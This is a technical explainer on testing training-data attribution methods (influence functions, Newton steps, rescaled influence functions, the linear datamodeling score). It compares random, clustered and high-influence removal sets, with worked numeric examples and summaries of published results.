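# Choosing which training points to delete when testing data attribution: random, clustered and high-influence removal sets

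## What a deletion test measures

Data attribution research traces a trained model's behaviour back to examples in its training data. Most of it is about estimating how the model would differ if some of those examples had been missing. Knowing this helps people find mislabelled or poisoned data, divide credit among data suppliers, make a model forget particular records, or explain a strange prediction. The direct approach is to delete the examples and retrain the model, but this can take as long as the original training run and must be repeated for each group of examples being studied. Attribution methods avoid retraining by using formulas to predict the change from the finished model.

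Researchers check such forecasts with a deletion test. They delete a group of training points, retrain the model, and compare the change they measure with the change the method forecast. The same method can look accurate or poor depending on how they pick the groups.

### The retraining effect

A removal set, written T, is a group of training points that the experimenter deletes together before retraining. Write θ for the parameters (the adjustable numbers) of the model trained on all the data, and θ₋T for the parameters after retraining without T. A model may have millions of parameters and few people want a list of how each one moved, so the experimenter also fixes a function f that boils the parameters down to a single number. The retraining effect of T is

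f(θ₋T) − f(θ)

and the predicted effect is the value that an attribution method gives for the same difference without retraining. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, set the problem up in this form. The sign is only a convention. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, a paper that introduced an attribution method of that name for neural networks, subtract the other way round (full model minus the model without the point), so anyone putting numbers from two papers side by side should check the direction first.

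The function f is usually one of three quantities. The first is the model's prediction on a query, the test example on which we want to explain the model's behavior. For a linear model, this is the raw score θ·x, where x holds the query's features. The second is the loss on the query, which measures how badly the model predicts the correct label. The third is the self-loss, the total loss on the deleted points themselves. Cross-validation also evaluates a model on points left out of its training. Averaged over all deleted sets of size k, the change in self-loss is the amount by which the leave-k-out cross-validation loss exceeds the training loss.

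Unlike the other two, self-loss cannot have a negative retraining effect if training always reaches the minimum. The full model has the lowest possible loss on all the data, so retraining cannot lower the total loss. The retrained model has the lowest possible loss on the remaining points, so retraining cannot raise the loss on those points. The loss on the deleted points must therefore rise or stay the same.

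The choice of f can change how training points rank even when their effects are computed exactly. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and computed exactly how a single training step on each point would change several measures of the same query. Ranking the points by change in the query's loss gave a clearly different order from ranking them by change in its logit, the raw score the model gives a class. A method built to predict logits can therefore do badly against measured losses even if it has no approximation error. Li and colleagues conclude that disagreement with a reference counts as an estimator's failure only when both have the same specification.

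Deletion tests on neural networks are also noisy, because the networks start from random weights and see the data in random order, so two runs on identical data end in different places. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has one minimum, so retraining to convergence gives one definite θ₋T. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reports that the number of training runs needed to estimate one point's effect to within a standard deviation σ grows at least as fast as 1/σ². For *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues retrained between 5 and 100 times on each subset and averaged the results. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a precaution for single deletions that takes less compute. Within each random seed, the run without the point uses the same starting weights, data order and batches as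 the full run, with only that example missing.

Noise is one reason to delete points in groups rather than one at a time. In the reinforcement learning experiments in *RL-IF* (2026), removing a single record often barely changed the final behaviour, while repeated runs varied a good deal.

### Three ways to forecast it

The estimators relevant here all use gradients and the Hessian. The gradient gᵢ is the slope of the loss on training point i at the trained parameters θ. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. At the minimum, the gradients of all the training points sum to zero. Deleting T leaves gradients that no longer sum to zero, so the parameters move to a new minimum, and they move further in directions where the loss curves gently.

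The influence function (IF) comes from giving every training point a weight of 1, shaving a tiny amount off the weights of the points in T, and noting how fast the parameters move. It then extrapolates in a straight line to weight zero. The forecast change in the parameters is

IF(T) = sum over i in T of H⁻¹gᵢ

This formula keeps the full H, including the curvature that the deleted points supplied. After the deletion that curvature is gone, so the parameters are freer to move than IF assumes. The Newton step (NS) puts this right by subtracting H_T, the part of the Hessian that came from T:

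NS(T) = (H − H_T)⁻¹ × (sum over i in T of gᵢ)

NS is exact when the loss is quadratic, as in ordinary least squares. For other losses it leaves out the way curvature changes as the parameters travel. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed an estimator that sits between the two. Their rescaled influence function (RIF) takes the Newton step for each point deleted alone and adds the results up:

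RIF(T) = sum over i in T of (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ

where Hᵢ is the curvature from point i.

An ordinary average can show the difference. The average of five 0s and five 10s is 5, the θ that minimises the sum of ½(θ − xᵢ)², so it counts as a trained model with one parameter. Each number contributes 1 to the curvature, so H = 10, and each 10 has gradient 5 − 10 = −5. Deleting all five 10s lowers the average to 0, a retraining effect of −5. IF gives −25/10 = −2.5, half the true effect. NS gives −25/(10 − 5) = −5, the exact effect. RIF gives −25/9, about −2.8, because it adjusts the curvature for each point's own deletion but not for the other four.

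RIF does poorly in that example because the five points are identical and each supplies only a tenth of the curvature. It does much better when single points carry a lot of curvature in directions of their own. The quantity that decides this is leverage, the share of the curvature in a point's own direction that the point itself supplies. In logistic regression the leverage of point i is

hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) · xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

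where ŷᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the positive class. The curvature from one point is then a multiple of xᵢxᵢᵀ, its gradient is a multiple of xᵢ, and a standard identity for such matrices, the Sherman–Morrison formula, reduces the one-point Newton step to the point's IF divided by 1 − hᵢ. A leverage of 0.01 changes the forecast by about 1%, a leverage of 0.5 doubles it, and a leverage of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

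The leverages of all training points add up to at most the number of parameters. With 10,000 points and 10 parameters, the average leverage is therefore at most 0.001, and IF and RIF almost coincide. With 2,000 parameters, the average can reach 0.2, which corresponds to a correction of 25%, so IF and RIF differ mainly in models with many parameters per training point. For the gap between RIF and NS, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove an upper bound that grows with the square of the number of deleted points and with the overlap between different points' gradients and curvatures. When the overlap is slight, adding up one-point corrections introduces little error.

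The denominator 1 − h is older than RIF. It appears in the one-point Newton estimate for logistic regression, which goes back to work by Daryl Pregibon in 1981 and which Park and colleagues use as the starting point for TRAK. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that the TRAK paper then drops the denominator, on the grounds that leaving it out does not significantly affect performance. The TRAK paper mainly measured performance by rank agreement over random subsets. The denominator might have mattered more with different removal sets.

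IF and RIF are additive, meaning that the forecast for a set is the sum of the forecasts for its members. NS is not additive. In the average example, the Newton step for deleting a single 10 is −5/9, and five of those sum to about −2.8, but the Newton step for deleting all five together is −5. With an additive method, one score per training point is enough to forecast the effect of deleting any set, and the set of size k with the largest predicted effect is the k points with the largest scores. However, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out, choosing points by rank in this way ignores interactions between them, because each point counts for the same amount whichever other points are deleted with it.

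| Estimator | Additive in the parameters? | Work for each new removal set |
|---|---|---|
| IF | Yes | A sum, after one inversion of H and one gradient per training point |
| RIF | Yes | A sum; in logistic regression the leverages come from the same H⁻¹ |
| NS | No | A new inverse Hessian |
| Retraining | No | A new training run |

Outside logistic regression and similar models, RIF may need a separate inversion for each training point at the start, but it needs no further inversions for each removal set. For very large models, even inverting H once is infeasible, so practical methods approximate the inverse.

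The table describes forecasts of the parameters, but a test needs a forecast of f. This is usually obtained by multiplying the forecast parameter change by the gradient of f, which preserves additivity as long as f is the same for every set, as it is for a prediction or a loss on a fixed query. For self-loss, f depends on T, and Koh and colleagues note that IF is then no longer additive. If g_T is the summed gradient of the set, the forecast is g_TᵀH⁻¹g_T, so two identical points get four times the predicted effect of one. Another option is to evaluate f at the forecast parameters and compute the change, which accounts for the curvature of f but gives up strict additivity whenever f is not linear. Rubinstein and Hopkins did this in their main experiments and saw little difference from the linear version. Koh and colleagues found that it reduced the error for loss on a query but helped little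 for self-loss.

### Order and scale

Each removal set has a retraining effect and a predicted effect, and the predictions can be right in two different ways. They can put the sets in the correct order, from least to most consequential. The usual measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The predictions can also have the correct size, which shows up as a line of slope 1 when predicted effects are plotted against retraining effects, or as a small average error.

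Here are four invented removal sets and two invented methods.

| Removal set | Retraining effect | Method 1 predicts | Method 2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Method 1 always predicts half the true effect, so its rank correlation is 1 but its average error is 2.5. Method 2 swaps A and B, which lowers its rank correlation to 0.8, but its average error is only 1. Which is better depends on the task. Someone deciding which batch of data to inspect first needs the order and would choose Method 1. Someone who must know whether a deletion will push a loan applicant's score below a cut-off needs the size of the effect. So does anyone building a machine unlearning scheme that adds noise to hide its prediction error, because the amount of noise depends on how large that error is.

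Pearson's correlation, which uses the values themselves instead of the ranks used by Spearman's, does not reveal the halving either. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves both correlations unchanged, and Method 1 scores 1 on both. *RL-IF* reports both coefficients for its removal tests. Comparing them can reveal a curved relationship, but not a common scale factor. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), a widely used rank correlation over random subsets of the training data, has the same limitation.

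IF tends to make the same kind of error as Method 1. Rubinstein and Hopkins's later paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), describes IF as good at capturing the pattern of a model's changes but often wrong about their scale, usually understating them. Their earlier paper offers a reason why the order is preserved. If most points have about the same leverage, IF understates all the changes by about the same factor, which leaves their order the same.

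Method 1 preserves the order of the sets only if it scales every effect by the same factor, and whether it does can depend on how the removal sets are chosen. Suppose a fifth set, E, is picked by some other rule and has a retraining effect of 5, which Method 1 predicts exactly. E's retraining effect places it between B and C, but Method 1 ranks it highest, above D, because it still halves the effects of the other four sets. Adding this correctly predicted set lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.7.

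### Which sets, and who picks them

No test can cover every possible removal set. A training set of 1,000 points has about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of size 10, and testing them all would take some eight trillion years even if each retraining took a thousandth of a second. Real tests cover a few dozen to a few hundred removal sets, or sometimes a couple of thousand for a small model, so they need a rule for building the sets, called a construction.

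Deletion tests commonly use three kinds of removal set. Random sets contain points drawn uniformly from the whole training set, or sometimes from one class. Clustered sets contain points that are close together, either in the value of one feature or in distance across all features. High-influence sets come from the points that an attribution method, usually influence functions, scores as most important for a query.

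Random sets are the easiest to make and describe, but researchers have long worried about relying on them alone. Koh and colleagues observe that deleting random points from a large training set should change the parameters little, which makes the effect easy to predict, whereas people mostly want to know about groups that belong together, such as all the points from one data source. Deleting one member of such a group may matter little because the remaining members make up for it, but deleting the whole group may still change the model considerably. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a coherent group's effect often exceeds the sum of its members' separate effects. An additive method can represent that excess only by giving individual points scores that are too large.

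The result of a deletion test depends as much on who picks the removal sets as on the rule for picking them. In one kind of test, the experimenter fixes a collection of sets and every method predicts the effects of removing them. The retraining effects are the same for all methods, so any difference between two methods' scores comes from their predictions. In the other kind, the experimenter deletes the points each method ranks highest and retrains, and the method whose deletions do the most damage scores best. Papers often use both kinds. Bae and colleagues scored methods on shared random subsets and also checked whether deleting each method's top-ranked points made the retrained model misclassify a query that the original model had classified correctly.

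*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, uses two tests on the language model GPT-2. The first, shared by all methods, uses 100 random subsets that each keep half of the training blocks. The second deletes the 50 to 300 blocks that each method ranks highest, and a control deletes the same number at random.

Both kinds of test can use high-influence sets, so they are easy to confuse. *Datamodels* (2022) used several heuristics to pick sets for each query, then compared forecasts with measured effects on all of them, so it was still testing forecast accuracy. When each method instead deletes the points it ranks highest, the test doesn't use the forecasts' values. A method that halves every predicted effect selects the same points as one with the right scale, so the two score the same. These tests rarely include NS because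 its predicted effects aren't additive, which leaves no quick way to find the set with the largest predicted effect.

A method can also be good at choosing which points to delete even when its ranking is mostly wrong. Tong and colleagues show that the approximations in TRAK can scramble the exact order of the training points but still separate the very influential ones from the weak ones. That separation may be enough for a method to do well on a test that deletes only the top-ranked points.

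## Random subsets and what they can show

To build a uniform removal set of size k, an experimenter draws k of the n training points at random without replacement, so that every group of k points is equally likely. The experimenter draws each new set independently from all n points, so two sets may share members. The experimenter does not use labels, features or attribution scores to choose the points.

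Uniformly random subsets look like the data they come from. If a data set has ten equally common classes, a random set of 100 points contains about ten from each, give or take three, so deleting it barely changes the class balance. Deleting a random set also leaves small groups mostly intact. If 20 of 10,000 points are near-copies of one another, fewer than one in 50 random sets of 100 points will contain two or more of them.

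A within-class random set is drawn the same way, but only from points with one label, so deleting it changes the class balance. In a logistic regression on two classes of 5,000 points each, a uniform deletion of 1,000 points takes about 500 from each class, while a within-class deletion of 1,000 leaves 4,000 points against 5,000. If the model fits well and has an unpenalised intercept, this imbalance lowers the log-odds of the thinned class by about ln(5,000/4,000) = 0.22 for every query. The particular points deleted add their own effects to this shift.

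That shift is the same for every set of 1,000 from the same class, so it does not affect how those sets rank against each other. Pooling sets from several classes, however, lets a method achieve a high rank correlation by predicting the shift for each class correctly, even if it cannot tell apart two sets from the same class. Computing the correlation separately for each class avoids this problem.

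### The linear datamodeling score

Most tests on random sets now report the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in the TRAK paper. Fix a query and a share α between 0 and 1. Draw M subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training data uniformly at random, each containing αn points. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query, f(S), averaging over several trainings if training is random. The attribution method supplies one score τᵢ for each training point, which estimates how much the point's presence adds to the output. Its forecast for a subset is the sum

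g(S) = sum over i in S of τᵢ

and the LDS for the query is the Spearman correlation between f(S₁), …, f(S_M) and g(S₁), …, g(S_M). Papers usually report the average over many queries.

The LDS is a deletion test, even though it sums the scores of the points that stay. Those scores sum to the total of all scores minus the scores of the deleted points, and the total is the same for every subset, so ranking subsets by g(S) is the same as ranking the deletions by their predicted effects. When α is 0.5, each removal set is half of the training data.

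Random subsets usually contain half of the training data. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a software library for data attribution, provides 100 models for each test setting, each trained on a random half of the data. It reserves the first 50 for methods that average their scores over several models and computes the LDS on the last 50. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reused those 50 subsets. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses 100 random halves, or 64 for diffusion models (image generators that start from noise). The 2026 test on GPT-2 described earlier also uses 100.

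Papers differ more in how often they train on each subset. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, trained three models per subset. Bae and colleagues averaged over up to 100 trainings for each of 100 subsets, which took as many as 10,000 training runs for one setting. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) notes that measures of this kind typically take hundreds or thousands of retrainings.

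An experimenter can draw random subsets before computing any attribution scores, so no method influences the sets used to test it. The same retrained models can also be used to test every method on every query. *dattri* uses 50 retrained models for 500 test images, whereas tailoring removal sets to each image would require training at least 500 models.

The average over random subsets is also well defined. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes the empirical LDS, computed on the M sampled subsets, from the population LDS, computed over the uniform distribution of all subsets of that size. The data, training procedure, query and α determine the population LDS, and drawing more subsets brings the empirical value closer to it. By contrast, an average over "coherent groups" is not defined until someone specifies a distribution over those groups.

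The LDS can also identify poor scores. Zhang and colleagues tested how well TRAK scores computed on substitute models predicted the behaviour of ResNet-9, a small image network. Scores from another ResNet-9 had an LDS of 0.32, compared with only 0.10 for scores from the larger ResNet-18 and 0.05 for scores from a logistic regression.

Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. For a method with no predictive value, the correlation on one query varies between collections of M subsets with a standard deviation of about 1/√(M − 1), or 0.14 for 50 subsets and 0.10 for 100. Averaging over queries reduces this variation less than averaging independent results would, because all the queries share the same retrained models. In another test, Zhang and colleagues found an LDS of 0.182 for scores from a pretrained GPT-2 and 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned version. Testing both on the same subsets cancels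 some of the sampling error, but a gap of 0.02 could still depend on which 50 subsets were drawn.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that the LDS evaluates attribution for a training procedure, not for one trained model. Some methods follow a single training run to explain the model it produced. The LDS compares their forecasts with the outputs of other models trained on other data, so a low score may arise partly because the LDS doesn't measure what these methods are designed to explain.

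### How small the signal is

Suppose that 10,000 training points have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the effects of deleting them really do add up. The summed score of k points drawn at random has a standard deviation of

√(k × (1 − k/n))

which for k = 100 is about 10. Positive and negative scores mostly cancel. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 100 highest average about 2.67 and sum to about 267. That is nearly 27 standard deviations from the average random set, so no realistic number of random draws will produce anything like it.

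Retraining noise does not shrink with the signal. Suppose its standard deviation is 20 in the same units, whichever points are removed. If the effects of random sets have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation σ, the expected Pearson correlation between predicted and measured effects is only s/√(s² + σ²), even for a perfect method.

| Removal sets | Standard deviation of the true effects | Expected correlation for a perfect method |
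|---|---|---|
| 1 random point | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 random points | 10 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 random points | 50 | 0.93 |

With 100 points deleted per set, even a perfect attribution method would have a mediocre expected correlation. Averaging about 17 trainings of each set would raise it to 0.90. The spread of the summed scores is greatest at α = 0.5, so deleting half the data does better with one training per set, which is a good reason to choose that value. That spread, 50, is still less than a fifth of the effect of deleting the 100 top-scoring points, which would stand out from the noise after a single retraining. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* instead corrects the measured LDS for training noise.

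Results from Deng and colleagues fit this arithmetic. They trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, and tested attribution methods by deleting single images and with the LDS. For the logistic regression, every method beat chance on both tests. For the neural network, no method worked well on single deletions, but TRAK, averaged over 50 models, did well on the LDS. Deng and colleagues relate the poor results on single deletions to the network's non-convex loss, which has many minima. Signal size probably contributes too, because with 5,000 points a random half has about 35 times the spread of a single point.

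The calculation assumes that many points each matter a little. If only ten of the 10,000 points matter to a query, a random set of 100 misses all ten about 90% of the time, so only about ten of 100 such sets provide any information about them. A random half of the training data contains about five of the ten, which solves the coverage problem, but each measured effect then combines the effects of several important points.

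### An error shared by every set

Deleting half the data is a severe test of influence functions (IF), because they still use the curvature computed on the full data. But when the removal sets are random and all the same size, the resulting error may not affect a rank correlation at all.

Let T be a uniform removal set containing a share p of the training data. If there are many more points than parameters and the penalty on large weights is small, T supplies close to a share p of the curvature in every direction, so H_T ≈ pH. Putting this into the Newton step gives

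NS(T) ≈ (H − pH)⁻¹ × (sum over i in T of gᵢ) = IF(T)/(1 − p)

The IF forecast is therefore about 1 − p times the Newton forecast. It is 1% too small when T holds 1% of the data, 30% too small at 30%, and 50% too small at 50%. Every set in the collection has the same p, so every forecast shrinks by the same factor and their order doesn't change.

The earlier example of averaging ten numbers shows this. There are 252 ways to delete five of the ten, and for each of them IF predicts exactly half of the true change, yet its LDS at α = 0.5 is a perfect 1.

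Mixing set sizes can reveal the error. Suppose deleting a certain 10% of the data changes a prediction by 10, and deleting a certain 50% changes it by 16. IF predicts changes of 9 and 8 under the formula above, which reverses the order. An LDS computed at one value of α doesn't compare sets of different sizes, so it misses this reversal. Reporting the slope or the average error alongside the rank correlation is a simpler remedy and takes no extra training.

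The factor is about the same for every set because uniformly random sets all remove nearly the same share of the curvature. This becomes less accurate when there are many parameters per training point, and the factor starts to vary even between random sets. A rule that picks similar points can make the factor vary much more, because such points may supply most of the curvature in a few directions and almost none in the rest.

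### What a sum of scores leaves out

The LDS also cannot measure how well a method predicts joint effects, because it tests only g(S), a sum of separate scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with four groups of training data. The model succeeds if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Each group's Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which the groups could be added, is 1/4.

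Every pair of groups therefore has a summed score of 1/2, but only four of the six pairs succeed, while {1, 2} and {3, 4} fail. Because the sums are all equal, they don't rank the pairs and the LDS is undefined, even though the Shapley values are exactly right. A method that predicts each pair's outcome directly can get all six right and reach a rank correlation of 1.

Heidari and colleagues measured the same loss on retrained models. They trained small transformers on a reasoning task with eight removable groups of data, in which some groups could substitute for each other and others had to be present together. They then built several datamodels, which are functions fitted to retraining results to predict the outcome for any subset. They compared each datamodel's direct predictions with the sums of its Shapley values on the same unseen subsets of four groups.

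| Datamodel | Rank correlation of summed scores (LDS) | Rank correlation of direct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Quadratic | 0.377 | 0.730 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.738 |
| Tensor train | 0.358 | 0.697 |

The linear datamodel has no joint effects, so reducing it to single scores loses nothing and its two figures are equal. The other three predict outcomes about twice as well as it does, but all four have similar LDS values. Heidari and colleagues chose Shapley values to reduce the datamodels to single scores for this comparison, but the LDS does not require them. Another set of scores might do a little better, but the linear datamodel, which was fitted directly to the outcomes as a sum of contributions, reached only 0.341.

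Heidari and colleagues built this task to contain strong interactions, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on subsets of documents about sports and music, a linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in unseen outcomes and a single tensor datamodel explained 67%.

The Newton step (NS) has the same problem because it is not additive. Summing one-point Newton steps gives RIF's forecast, so the resulting LDS measures RIF's accuracy. To test NS on random subsets, the experimenter has to make a separate forecast for each subset and correlate those forecasts with the retraining effects.

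Direct predictions on random subsets can also mislead. In a larger task with 24 groups, Heidari and colleagues fitted datamodels to subsets that included each group with probability one half, and tested them on 256 more such subsets. They also deleted all three groups from which the model could learn one needed relation and kept the other 21.

| Datamodel | Error on random subsets (share of variance) | Error when deleting all three suppliers of a relation |
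|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| Quadratic | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Sparse cubic | 0.271 | 6.292 |

The sparse cubic datamodel is the best of these three on random subsets and by far the worst at forecasting the joint deletion. The choice of groups explains only part of that failure, because the sparse cubic datamodel also did worst when a single group was deleted, with an error of 3.1 against 1.2 for the linear one. Only about one random subset in 7,000 keeps 21 or more of the 24 groups, so the datamodels were fitted to almost no small deletions from the full data. The LDS at α = 0.5 also tests deletions of about half the data, although people who use attribution often want to know about small ones.

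### Group structure tested on uniform groups

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, used random sets to study what happens inside a group. They reason that because a group's forecast is a sum, a forecast near zero may come from members that all matter little or from large effects that cancel. They split each removal set into clusters of points with similar gradients, computed the IF forecast for each cluster, and gave each forecast its own weight. The weights come from a formula that includes the curvature of the deleted points, so the result lies between IF and a full Newton step.

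They tested this on a logistic regression that separates dogs from fish, a neural network for handwritten digits, and a ResNet-9 for small colour photographs. For each share of data to delete, they drew 100 groups uniformly at random, with overlap allowed and no class quotas, and forecast how deleting each group would change the loss on each of 100 queries. They measured accuracy by raw R², 1 minus the ratio of the squared forecast errors to the variation in the true effects. They did not rescale the forecasts first, so forecasts that are consistently too large or too small lower R².

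To get the true effects, they used the proximal Bregman response rather than retraining. For each group, they started from the finished model and searched for parameters that undo the group's contribution to the loss while staying close to the original model in both outputs and parameters. This avoids the noise of fresh training runs, but it is closer than retraining to what influence functions approximate in neural networks, so the figures below probably make all three forecasts look more accurate than retraining would. Each cell gives the median rank correlation over the queries, then the median R².

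| Model and share deleted | IF | IF with one weight per group | Two clusters, two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 30% | 0.984 / 0.862 | 0.981 / 0.891 | 0.989 / 0.945 |
| Digit network, 10% | 0.997 / 0.978 | 0.997 / 0.993 | 0.998 / 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, 1% | 0.986 / 0.891 | 0.986 / 0.965 | 0.989 / 0.975 |

Rank correlation is nearly the same for all the methods, and for the logistic regression it is even higher for plain IF than for the version with one weight, which has the better R². Part of the gap in R² comes from the shared error described above. If every forecast is a fraction c of the true effect, and the effects average zero, then R² is 1 − (1 − c)². Deleting 30% of the data makes c about 0.7 and R² about 0.91, close to the 0.921 that Choi and colleagues report for IF on the digit network at that share. But a shared factor cannot explain the ResNet-9 result, because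 deleting 1% of the data should barely lower R², yet IF reaches only 0.891. Perhaps a few unusual images supply much of the gradient and curvature, so that IF's error varies even between random groups.

In one digit group that Choi and colleagues examine closely, one cluster contains 5,997 images and the other contains three. Across all 100 groups, leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution lowers the median R² from 0.995 to 0.636. So a uniform group does have internal structure that affects the forecast, but in this example that structure is three unusual images among thousands of ordinary ones.

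Uniform sampling splits natural groups, such as the patients from one hospital, across many removal sets. The results therefore support the two-cluster correction for random deletions, but do not show whether it helps when an entire group is deleted.

The same limit applies to a second finding, that IF makes larger errors on groups whose members' scores vary more. For groups of 1% of the data, the median rank correlation between this variation and the squared error was 0.87 for the logistic regression, 0.70 for the digit network and 0.53 for ResNet-9. For groups of half the data, it fell below 0.15 in all three models, perhaps because large groups drawn uniformly at random all have nearly the same variation.

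For groups of similar points, the relationship can reverse. In the example of five 0s and five 10s, IF's prediction for deleting all five 10s is off by 2.5, a squared error of 6.25, even though those points are identical and their scores do not vary. Deleting three 10s and two 0s, whose scores do vary, changes the average by −1. IF predicts −0.5, so the squared error is only 0.25.

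## Groups clustered by one feature or by distance

A clustered removal set is a group of similar points deleted together, and the five 10s in the averaging example are the simplest case. Experimenters choose these groups using the points' features (the numbers the model takes as input) or the gradients of their losses. Their methods differ in how much of a cluster they delete, which strongly affects how hard the test is for influence functions.

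### The recipes

Rubinstein and Hopkins delete nearest neighbours. To cluster by one feature, they:

1. pick a training point at random;
2. pick a feature at random;
3. delete the k points whose values of that feature are closest to the chosen point's value.

To cluster by distance, they:

1. pick a training point at random as the centre;
2. measure the Euclidean distance from the centre to every training point, using all the features;
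3. delete the k nearest points.

They build one set of each kind at each of 40 sizes, from 0.1% to 5% of the training data.

Koh and colleagues use the same one-feature recipe at 100 sizes, from 0.25% to 25% of the data. To group points by all their features, they:

1. split the training data into clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves each centre to the average of its points until the clusters settle;
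2. repeat this for 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 clusters, and add clusters from a hierarchical method, which joins nearby points step by step and sets the number of clusters itself;
3. pick one cluster at random from those with at least k points;
4. delete k random points from that cluster.

When the data is split into four clusters, at least one always holds a quarter or more of the points, so even the largest removal set can be drawn from a single cluster.

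Koh and colleagues also apply these four steps to the points' loss gradients. In logistic regression the gradient is (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, where yᵢ is the true label, 0 or 1. Two points with the same features and opposite labels therefore have gradients in opposite directions, so they share a feature cluster but usually not a gradient cluster. A point that the model fits well has a gradient close to zero, whatever its features are. If the model fits most of the data well, k-means may therefore put most of it into one large gradient cluster whose members have little else in common. The prediction of a large cluster is inferred from the formula and is not a published measurement.

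### Deleting the neighbourhood or a sample of it

Koh and colleagues' last step can leave most of a cluster in the training data. If we ignore the hierarchical clusters and assume that each k-means run produced clusters of equal size, a removal set with 0.25% of the data could come from any of 252 clusters, and would take about 22% of its cluster on average. A removal set with 20% of the data could come only from the run with four clusters, and would take 80% of one. With this method, larger sets also take a larger share of their cluster, so that share, rather than set size, may explain a change in accuracy between small and large sets.

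Rubinstein and Hopkins delete the k points nearest the centre, so every remaining point is at least as far away as the deleted ones. Their sets can still miss part of a natural group or include points from outside it. If 500 points belong together and k is 100, the other 400 remain. If only 30 belong together, the method deletes those 30 and 70 unrelated points.

### Why similar points matter more together

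Each training point adds curvature to the loss along the direction of its own features, so similar points add it along nearly the same direction. If only one of them is removed, the others still keep the parameters from moving far in that direction. Removing the whole group may leave little curvature there, and the parameters can then move a long way.

Proposition 4 in Koh and colleagues' paper gives the size of this effect for exact copies. It covers linear classifiers whose loss depends only on the raw score and the label, such as logistic regression. If the removal set consists of k identical copies of one point, each with leverage h, the Newton step (NS) and influence function (IF) forecasts of a query's raw score satisfy

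NS = IF / (1 − kh)

The proof is short. Every copy has a gradient that is the same multiple of x and a curvature c·xxᵀ, so deleting k copies removes kc·xxᵀ from the Hessian. The Sherman–Morrison formula then gives

(H − kc·xxᵀ)⁻¹x = H⁻¹x / (1 − kc·xᵀH⁻¹x)

and c·xᵀH⁻¹x is the leverage h. The rescaled influence function (RIF) corrects each copy as if all the others stayed, so it equals IF/(1 − h).

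The same algebra holds for least squares, where NS is exact. This table gives each forecast as a share of the true effect.

| Removal set | IF | RIF | NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy with leverage 0.02, the others kept | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| All 25 copies with leverage 0.02 each | 50% | 51% | 100% |
| One point with leverage 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

If the copies are deleted one at a time, IF is almost exact and RIF is exact, but the 25 separate effects add up to only 51% of the effect of deleting them together. IF has the same error for the 25 copies as for the single point with leverage 0.5, so an experimenter cannot tell from that error alone whether it came from one unusual point or a group of ordinary ones. RIF corrects the error only for the single point.

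Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee for RIF assumes an upper limit on the overlap between different points, a condition they call cross-sample incoherence. They expect the overlap to be small in high dimensions, where different points tend to have nearly perpendicular gradients. For two copies of a point, the overlap in curvature equals their leverage, which is 0.02 here. If no other point or pair in the data has a larger value, their theorem covers removal sets of up to 24 points, so it does not cover removing all 25 copies.

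The proposition also shows why deleting a whole cluster is a harder test than deleting a sample from it. Suppose a cluster contains 50 copies with leverage 0.018 each, which together supply 90% of the curvature in their direction. IF captures 82% of the effect of deleting ten copies, but only 10% of the effect of deleting all 50.

A penalty on large weights reduces the effect, because it adds curvature that remains after any deletion. Koh and colleagues show that NS for copies lies between IF and (1 + σ/λ) times IF, where λ is the strength of the penalty and σ is the largest curvature of the unpenalised loss in any direction. This range is wide when the penalty is weak. In their experiments σ was much larger than λ, so the bound alone would allow large errors.

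IF ranks removal sets correctly if the factor 1/(1 − kh) is the same for all of them, but with clusters the factor can vary a lot. Suppose group P supplies 80% of the curvature in its direction and IF forecasts an effect of 2, while group Q supplies 10% in its own direction and IF forecasts 4.5. In least squares the true effects are 10 and 5, so IF ranks the groups in the wrong order. Koh and colleagues built a two-dimensional data set to produce this kind of failure. It contains many copies of four distinct points, two of opposite classes on each axis. They chose the points' distances from the origin so that the factor grows quickly for some copies and slowly for others. A plot of the IF forecasts against the NS forecasts shows two separate lines instead of one.

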